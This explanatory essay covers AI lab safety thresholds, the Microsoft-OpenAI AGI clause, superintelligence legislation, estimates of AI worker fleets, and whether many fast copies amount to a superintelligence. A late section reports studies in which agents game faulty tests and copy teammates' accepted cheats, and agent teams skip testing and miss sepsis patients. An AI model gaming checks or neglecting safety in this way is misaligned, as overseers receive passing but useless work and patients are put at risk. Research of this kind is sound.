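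Anthropic's estimate was also very close to the threshold. Its public figure in August was less than a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its risk report. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Nobody can measure research progress to within 2 percent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning.

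METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's public findings and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. She wrote this four days before the company announced that it had.

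Much depends on the baseline. METR's investigation found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported. Anthropic's policy uses a different comparison, with the fastest extended progress that the company has seen without significant help from AI. For example, imagine an index of ability that rose by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 25 in 2026. Progress in 2026 is 2.5 times as fast as before 2025, but only 1.7 times as fast as in 2025. If AI contributed little in 2025, that year could belong in the baseline and the lab would fall short of a doubling. If AI was already important in 2025, the lab would pass easily. (The policy requires "extended" progress to cover at least three generations of models, so one good year might not count anyway.)

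Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Zinner points out that the withheld material includes forecasts for future models, and the November decision depended on such expectations.

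### What a company must do after crossing

Anthropic can meet the threshold without having to pause, but it must then carry out ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models systematically for bad intentions, and publish its findings for outside review. It must also get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the members of the public it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already achieved a version of that last goal, for its biological weapons safeguards, on 6 October. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item based on a Financial Times report, states that the company has activated part of its policy.

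The same policy recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including protecting models against well-resourced attackers and making sure that not even a company's chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own, because it argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

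Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Such evidence would be hard to find with OpenAI and Google close behind. If Anthropic had it, it would wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety case and Anthropic has yet to match them.

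The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that the company had met the threshold but its newest released model had not. The threshold concerns the pace of the whole lab, while the duties attached to highly capable models depend on a single model, so it is unclear whether those duties already apply. They include mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports.

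OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. It won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release. If a model reached Critical in self-improvement, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards that level needs. The halt could last indefinitely, which gives the company a strong reason to decide that no model has reached Critical.

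Nobody outside OpenAI checked that judgement for GPT-5.5, according to the critique of its red line. Outside organisations tested the model in biology and cybersecurity, leaving self-improvement as the only tracked category without an external evaluator. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes apply its highest level, Critical, in cybersecurity. After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol as High, it announced in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for a newer model. Using the same cautious standard for self-improvement would partly make up for the lack of good tests.

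Google DeepMind requires a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve it before general release, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the rules. In 2025 the company extended this approach to large internal deployments of models that reach the research thresholds, according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. This matters because a lab that automated its research might not release the model at all. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company said it had not yet automated its research.

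### Why the companies watch research instead of superintelligence

Anthropic's policy gives two reasons for concentrating on AI research. The company finds ability in this field easier to assess than ability in others, such as energy or weapons development, and it says faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers on its list very quickly.

A threshold based on automated research also gives a lab time to prepare. Suppose a lab takes a year to go from automated research to superintelligence, and also needs a year to secure its computers against a hostile government. If the duty to improve security begins with automated research, the lab finishes the work just as superintelligence arrives, whereas a duty that begins with superintelligence leaves the new system vulnerable to theft for a year. With a research threshold, the company also doesn't have to decide whether superintelligence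 means outperforming every person or every organisation.

The main drawback of a threshold based on acceleration is that a lab could reach superintelligence without crossing it. If its models improved at the same rate every year, they would eventually surpass all human experts without meeting Anthropic's speed test. Such a lab should meet the ability test at some point, but only when AI could replace its entire research staff. A lab might keep a few dozen people whose judgement it valued while the rest of its work was already far beyond human ability.

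A lab can also cross the acceleration threshold long before it has anything like a superintelligence, as Anthropic apparently has. Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Models of research speed-up differ on whether it compounds, so Anthropic's announcement cannot establish when superintelligence will arrive. Acceleration seems to be a good trigger for precautions, but weak evidence that a lab has reached superintelligence.

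Anthropic appears to think its own policy is incomplete. In a roadmap published in October, it argued that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with rules on the pace of research, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

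For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI so that a commercial partner would not control something so powerful. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. According to a timeline on the blog monkfrom.earth, a later definition tied AGI to roughly $100 billion in profit.

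In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

The panel procedure lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced new terms with fixed dates. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026), a software developer who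 writes about AI, compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Both sides might prefer fixed dates because a dispute over when AGI arrived could involve large sums. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue owes its partner 20 percent of it until AGI arrives. Each year earlier that the panel dates AGI's arrival would save the company $10 billion and cost the partner the same amount. Each side would hire experts to defend whichever of the many definitions suited it. Such a dispute could easily have followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, his remark could have looked like a first step towards ending the payments, but by September 2026 it had no contractual effect.

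The profit definition would have been easier to apply, since accountants can measure profit. But a company could earn $100 billion from advertising with a mediocre model, or keep a superintelligence for its own research and earn nothing from it. The fixed dates are the easiest to apply, but they don't depend on what AI systems can do. If OpenAI builds a superintelligence in 2029, Microsoft's licence will run for another three years, an outcome the original clause was meant to prevent.

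A duty tied to "AGI" invites a dispute over what the term means when the most money depends on the answer. Using a countable measure instead may fail to capture what the duty was meant to achieve. A contract could reduce the problem by naming several observable conditions, such as a set share of research projects completed without human help, and by choosing the assessors before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. The parties would still argue, but about narrower questions.

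### Definitions for a ban and for a bill

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). A signatory's essay in Asia Times describes superintelligence as AI systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

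An official trying to apply this to Anthropic in December 2026 could easily decide that Claude Fable 5.2 is not a superintelligence, because it still falls short of ordinary professional standards in some kinds of work. But a ban on *development* has to apply before the system exists, so the official would have to decide whether Anthropic's next training run is an attempt to build a superintelligence or just a better model. Both would use the same chips and much the same methods. A company's stated goals would be some evidence, but companies would learn to stop stating them.

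The definition works well enough for a public appeal, which has to tell people what the signatories fear. An enforceable ban would need a proxy that is easier to observe, such as the amount of computing power or the degree of research automation. The Future of Life Institute has moved in that direction. Techkoll reports that in November 2026 the institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

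In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced.

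The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The performance threshold is low, because matching humans in most domains is roughly what other definitions call AGI. A system could therefore count as a superintelligence under the bill without surpassing any expert. An official would also have to choose which humans and domains to use for the comparison, and decide how likely an escape from control must be before it counts as "potential".

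These problems matter less than they might, because the bill uses a compute threshold of 10^26 training operations, rather than the definition, to determine which models developers must submit. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the tests would give the department data for later proposals, including possible rules for superintelligence. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from superintelligence, approves of the bill apart from a few small issues.

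An official can apply the compute threshold with simple arithmetic. If a lab trains a model on 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the lab reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Purchase records and electricity bills would help the official check the lab's figures. California's SB 53, which is already law, uses the same number to define a frontier model.

The threshold will become less meaningful as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below the threshold. The threshold also counts only the computation used to make a model, so a lab has the same duties under the bill whether it runs ten copies of its model or ten million.

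## How many copies a lab can run and how much work they add up to

A lab with ten million copies is not far-fetched. The largest labs may already have enough chips for millions, although estimates vary enormously. Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of a word. The basic calculation is

number of workers = tokens the lab can generate per day / tokens one worker needs per day

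Outsiders can use a lab's chips to estimate how many copies of an AI it can run. Estimating how much work those copies add up to is harder, because nobody knows exactly how many tokens of AI output replace a day of human work.

### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT handled roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for business customers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day, in the lower part of the range. Epoch AI's final estimate was 19 trillion.

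People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens per day by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a lab's computing power by a rough guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

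All these figures cover only tasks the AI can do, so seven million AI "workers" that can debug a program but cannot run a project are not equivalent to seven million human employees.

One copy also counts as more than one worker in this sense. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second around the clock, it takes 4.4 million copies to generate 19 trillion tokens a day. Each copy produces as many tokens in a day as 18 people think in their working hours, so the 4.4 million copies count as 80 million workers.

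The speed at which a copy generates tokens is also a poor guide to how quickly it finishes a task. A copy that produces 100 tokens per second is "thinking" about 12 times as fast as a person. If it needs 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, it finishes in 17 minutes, but if it needs a million, it takes nearly three hours. When forecasts describe copies as 50 times as fast as humans, the figure often refers to the speed of thought.

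### Estimates for 2026

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees in March 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone five months earlier. The total is low because 01.me assumed a heavy workload for each digital employee, rather than because of a collapse in the number of chips. It assumed 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens for every second of a 40-hour week, which is about 12 times Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

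A more careful estimate of capacity comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open-weight model, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. The high figure is for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and the low one is for requests with 128,000, which are closer to what an agent reads when it works on a large codebase. The number of workers then depends on the tokens each needs per day:

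| Type of request | 240,000 tokens per worker | 8 million tokens per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.2 billion workers | 216 million |
| Long | 180 million | 5.4 million |

The highest entry is more than 1,300 times the lowest, although the chips are the same. The bottom row is probably the relevant one for agents doing research.

OpenAI's own computing power reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, after quadrupling in each of the previous two years. The estimate of 7 million workers assumed 1.1 million H100s in total. If computing power quadrupled again in 2026 and nothing else changed, the same method would give about 43 million workers by the end of the year. But most of them would be serving customers. If OpenAI used 6 percent of its chips to run AI researchers, instead of the 44 percent the estimate allows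 for running models, it would have about 6 million. This is a naive extrapolation, and newer models may well use more tokens per task.

### Forecasts of automated researchers

One of the best-known forecasts is in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He started from tens of millions of chips in 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At $0.03 per thousand tokens, a dollar buys 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so this output would match about 170 million researchers, which he rounded up to 200 million. He set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night. Epoch AI estimates that people think faster, and at its rate the same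 chips would match only about 20 million.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his earlier description of "powerful AI", in which the chips used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, but gives no calculation. He also describes each instance as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so together they would be much more capable than the same number of copies of a median human.

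The AI 2027 scenario follows a fictional lab whose models get faster and better. Its Agent-3 can do all the coding for AI research, and a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

| Forecast | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Copies × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, human speed | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |
| Situational Awareness, high speed | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
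| Amodei | Millions | 10 to 100 | Tens of millions or more |
| AI 2027, Agent-3 (March 2027) | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| AI 2027, Agent-4 (September 2027) | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |

The last column overstates what the copies can do, even by the forecasters' own estimates. The scenario equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with a quarter as many top human coders, 50,000, working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-4's 15 million researcher-equivalents make algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast, mainly because the lab runs short of compute for experiments.

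Fleets could also grow quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the number of AIs at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly growth in the chips available for running models (2.5 times) by yearly improvements in efficiency (10 times). Their main evidence for the efficiency figure is falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

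Prices can fall for reasons that don't let anyone run more copies, such as companies accepting lower profits, a point Genewein and colleagues make about recent price drops. With their figure of a fourfold yearly fall in computing costs, the population would grow only tenfold a year if chip growth stayed the same. A lab that started with 1 million workers would have 1 billion after three years of tenfold growth, and 15.6 billion after three years of 25-fold growth. Both figures assume the models' ability stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect labs to use some of the gains to run smarter models instead, which would mean fewer copies but possibly more research.

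### Trading copies for speed

A lab can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones on the same chips, but the proportional gain in speed is smaller than the loss in copies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, works through an example with 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that a lab might have in 2027.

The model's weights take up 5 terabytes of memory. To run as many copies as possible, the lab stores the weights on each chip along with the working records of 440 copies, which take up another 11 terabytes. The chip must read all 16 terabytes to produce one more token for every copy. It can read 720 terabytes per second, so each copy produces 45 tokens per second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies.

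To run copies as fast as possible, the lab spreads one set of weights over ten chips and uses it for only ten copies. Ten chips can read ten times as much per second as one, and they have only 5.3 terabytes to read, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is now 30 times as fast, but the lab has only 1,000 copies, 99.8 percent fewer than before, and the fleet's total output of tokens has fallen by a factor of about 15. Most of the loss comes from reading the same 5 terabytes of weights for ten copies instead of 440.

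Aschenbrenner used a more generous rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, under which a lab can replace k³ copies with one that is k² times as fast. With k = 2, eight copies become one that is four times as fast, and total output halves. Aschenbrenner assumed that copies would start at 5 times human speed and concluded that the lab could instead run 1 million at 100 times human speed.

This seems too many. At 5 times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Making them 20 times as fast requires a k of about 4.5, which divides their number by 89 and leaves about 220,000. Situational Awareness appears to have applied the rule as if all 100 million were already running at 5 times human speed. The correction matters less because Aschenbrenner also expected the automated researchers to make the software 10 or 100 times as fast soon after starting work.

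### The discount for duplicated effort

Multiplying copies by speed treats 100 people working for a year as equal to one person working for 100 years. For answering customers' emails, that is nearly right. For research it is usually wrong, for the reasons Trammell gave: many steps have to follow one another, and people repeat each other's work. A simple formula takes this into account:

output = speed × number^λ

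One unit is the output of a single copy at human speed. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if copies never get in each other's way and 0 if extra copies add nothing. Economists use similar exponents in models of research. Speed has no exponent because a group that works 100 times as fast gets through 100 days of its usual work each day, however well or badly it is organised. (This leaves out the time that it spends waiting for experiments.)

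With λ at 0.5, a lab has to quadruple the number of copies to double its output. One million copies at 100 times human speed then produce 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, while 100 million copies at human speed produce 10,000. Multiplying copies by speed gives 100 million for both fleets.

| Fleet | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million copies, 100 times human speed | 100 million | 3.2 million | 100,000 |
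| 100 million copies, human speed | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Agent-4: 300,000 copies, 50 times human speed | 15 million | 640,000 | 27,000 |

The formula also shows when a lab should trade copies for speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, the faster fleet produces more if λ is below 2/3. With Dean's chips, the same speedup means giving up more copies, so λ has to be below about 0.56. Dean expects labs to favour copies and speed about equally in 2027 and to move towards speed in 2028, as additional copies become less useful. Growth in the number of copies is discounted in the same way, so if λ is 0.5, 25 times as many copies produce only five times the output.

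Nobody has measured λ for AI research. The factor of 3 that Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for 30 times as many workers corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.3, but their guess partly reflects scarce chips as well as duplicated work. Aschenbrenner thought that a million times more research effort might speed up progress tenfold, which implies an even lower λ, again largely because chips are scarce.

He also reported an objection from his friend James Bradbury that he found perhaps the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, so if more researchers helped so much, academics should be contributing more to progress at the leading labs than they do. But academics have few chips and can't see the labs' code, while copies inside a lab would have access to both. The example is therefore better evidence that researchers need resources than that λ is close to zero.

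Copies may have a higher λ than people. Besides duplicating a trained copy, a lab could pool what many copies learn by averaging the changes that experience makes to their weights, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Labs can also train copies for teamwork. In AI 2027, the fictional lab gives Agent-3 research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together. But identical copies share blind spots, which would lower λ.

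### Experiments with groups of agents

Experiments so far suggest that the benefit of more agents depends mostly on how easily the work divides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared single agents with teams organised in four ways, across 180 combinations of models, teams and tasks. The study kept tools and token budgets comparable so that teams could not do better simply by using more computation.

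| Task | Result for teams compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | About 81% better with a coordinating agent |
| Searching the web | About 9% better when agents consulted each other directly |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a crafting game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the type of team |

In financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In the crafting game, every step changes what materials are left, so agents that divide up the plan use their budget explaining the situation to each other. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Agents that worked independently amplified errors about 17-fold, while a coordinator that checked their work kept this to about 4-fold.

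In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on the company's internal test of research questions. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents. Using nearly four times the tokens to get 1.9 times the score would correspond to a λ of about 0.5, but the comparison is loose, because a test score doesn't measure an amount of work and the token figures are averages over other uses. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities to work in parallel than research does.

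An experiment in February 2026 showed how λ can change during a project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. At first each agent could pick a different failing test and fix it. But compiling Linux was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. At that point, 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files and the new one for a random selection, which gave the agents different bugs to fix.

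The agents did not find that solution themselves. An organiser who is good at dividing problems can therefore raise λ a lot, and a lab whose AI could do the organising would get much more work from the same chips. The groups in these experiments were also tiny compared with the fleets in the forecasts. A fleet of 1 million is more than 60,000 times as large as Carlini's, and λ could easily be lower at that size.

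### Matching 20,000 experts

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years, the kind of effort Google DeepMind uses to define superintelligence, put in 200,000 expert-years. A lab would need 2,000 copies running at 100 times human speed to do that much work in one year. Agent-4's fleet would, by raw count, do 15 million years of work in a year, 75 times as much.

Duplicated effort changes the answer, but not always in the direction one might expect, because the experts also get in each other's way.

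| λ for the experts | λ for the copies | Copies needed at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 million |

If both groups have a λ of 0.5, the lab needs only 200 copies, because the experts' greater numbers add less while the copies' speed helps as much as before. But the experts are, by definition, well coordinated. If they waste no effort and the copies have a λ of 0.5, the lab needs 4 million copies. How well the experts coordinate relative to the copies can therefore change the requirement by a factor of 20,000, which matters far more than whether a lab can find chips for another few thousand copies.

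The lab would also have to divide the work into pieces that copies can finish. In late 2026, the best models completed about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. At 2,000 hours a year, 200,000 expert-years is 400 million hours, or 10 million week-long tasks. The lab would have to write 10 million assignments, find the roughly 5 million that went wrong, and combine the rest into a single result.

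Finally, the calculation assumes that every copy is as good as an expert. More copies can sometimes make up for lower quality. If a copy gets half as much done per hour as an expert, and λ is 0.5, the lab can make up the difference with four times as many copies. But if a problem needs an idea that no copy can have, more copies won't help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, even though their brains are about the same size.

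Speed might also improve the quality of a copy's work. A copy running at 100 times human speed for a year has a century of working time, more than enough for a person of ordinary ability to become an expert in something. The copy could become an expert too only if it kept learning from its work the whole time, and long-term memory was the area where GPT-5 scored zero in 2025.

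## Whether a lab full of fast human-level copies is a superintelligence

In principle, a few thousand fast human-level copies could do as many expert-years of work in one year as a large organisation does in ten, though each copy would be no cleverer than a capable person. People disagree about whether a lab with these copies would have a superintelligence or just a very large and fast workforce. No lab was in this position in December 2026, because the best models still fell short of professional standards in some kinds of work.

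### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind can be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Their combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
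- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do algebra and dogs cannot.

Each form is good at different tasks, and Bostrom calls those tasks its direct reach. In the reading guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once finish only slightly sooner than one. A collective does better on work that divides into parts, such as auditing a thousand companies. But any of the three could eventually build the other two, so Bostrom considers their indirect reach the same and treats them as equivalent for practical purposes.

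One human-level copy running 100 times as fast as a person would arguably meet the definition of a speed superintelligence by itself. The collective definition is harder to meet, because "any existing cognitive system" presumably includes today's companies. A lab could meet both definitions without having a quality superintelligence.

### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that the lab has a superintelligence goes like this:

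1. Each copy matches a capable human at most cognitive work.
2. The lab can run very many copies, and run them very fast.
3. When the lab organises them well, the copies outperform large human organisations at virtually all tasks.
4. What counts is what the whole system achieves, not how clever any one part of it is.
5. Therefore the lab has a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues would find it hard not to call a huge fleet of fast copies a superintelligence, "even though each individual AGI system may be at human level". Later in the same report, they are more cautious and leave open whether groups of copies could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks. This matters because their definition of superintelligence requires superiority at virtually all tasks.

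The first two premises describe the lab, and the dispute is about the other two. Going from "most cognitive work" to "virtually all tasks" is a large step. If no copy can do a certain kind of work, a million copies can't do it either. Suppose the copies can do 95 percent of all kinds of work, and a large project needs 20 kinds. If the gaps fall at random, the copies can complete only about 36 percent of such projects without help (0.95 to the power of 20). The lab could hire people with the missing skills, as a company would, but then some of the system's ability would belong to its human staff.

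### Shared blind spots

Human groups are usually better at cognitive tasks than individuals of similar average ability, according to the studies collected in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. Members can specialise, their random errors cancel out when they average their estimates, and they notice each other's mistakes. In a 1932 experiment with groups of four, most of the suggestions that groups rejected on the hardest puzzles were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had spotted the error.

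All of this works because people differ. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses 30 percent of the bugs in a program. If they miss different bugs independently, only about six bugs in a million get past all ten. Suppose instead that the reviewers are copies of one model. Each still misses 30 percent, but a tenth of all bugs are of a kind the model never notices. Whether there are ten copies or a million, together they will miss about 10 percent of the bugs.

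Human variety also produces exceptional people. An organisation of 30,000 can give the mathematics to its best mathematician and the negotiating to its best negotiator. Copies of one model all have the same mathematical ability, although a lab can run the model many times and keep the best attempt if it can identify it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together. They note that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, with the same model given different instructions, and that the gains come mostly from doing many things at once.

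### Cheating and unchecked work in teams of agents

Cheating can spread through a group of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

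Seven percent of agents running one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent. It stayed at 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated, so cheating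 does not always spread.

The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is good for a lab that runs Opus 5.5, but it shows how much a fleet of copies depends on the character of one model, whereas 84 people would be unlikely to all behave equally well or equally badly.

Vaid measured willingness to break a rule, not ability, and every task involved the same kind of faulty test. Still, a fleet of copies that does millions of tasks has to rely heavily on automatic checks. If copies learn from each other how to satisfy a faulty check, the lab could receive a lot of useless work that passes.

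*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

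Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, a program written by a team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than one written by a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap. But stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

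These results do not show that teams are less capable, because the two goals conflicted, and a program that missed more patients also saved more money. The study builds on an earlier paper by Shen and colleagues, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. But a team in which nobody runs the finished program will miss other kinds of faults too, and a million copies have far more places where one copy's work has to fit another's.

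Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Teams were nearly as safe as a single agent when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. Human organisations have the same failing and often use the same remedy. This failing would weaken the case for premise 3 only if copies were worse than employees at taking responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare the agents with people.

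### New concepts and slow experiments

Some tasks may be impossible for any of the copies. One possible reason is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis proposed by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. Models that learn mainly from human writing inherit concepts such as force and causality, which people took millennia to work out by observing the world. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because something has to experience the physical world and connect that experience to symbols. If he is right, current models might become superhuman only in speed and memory.

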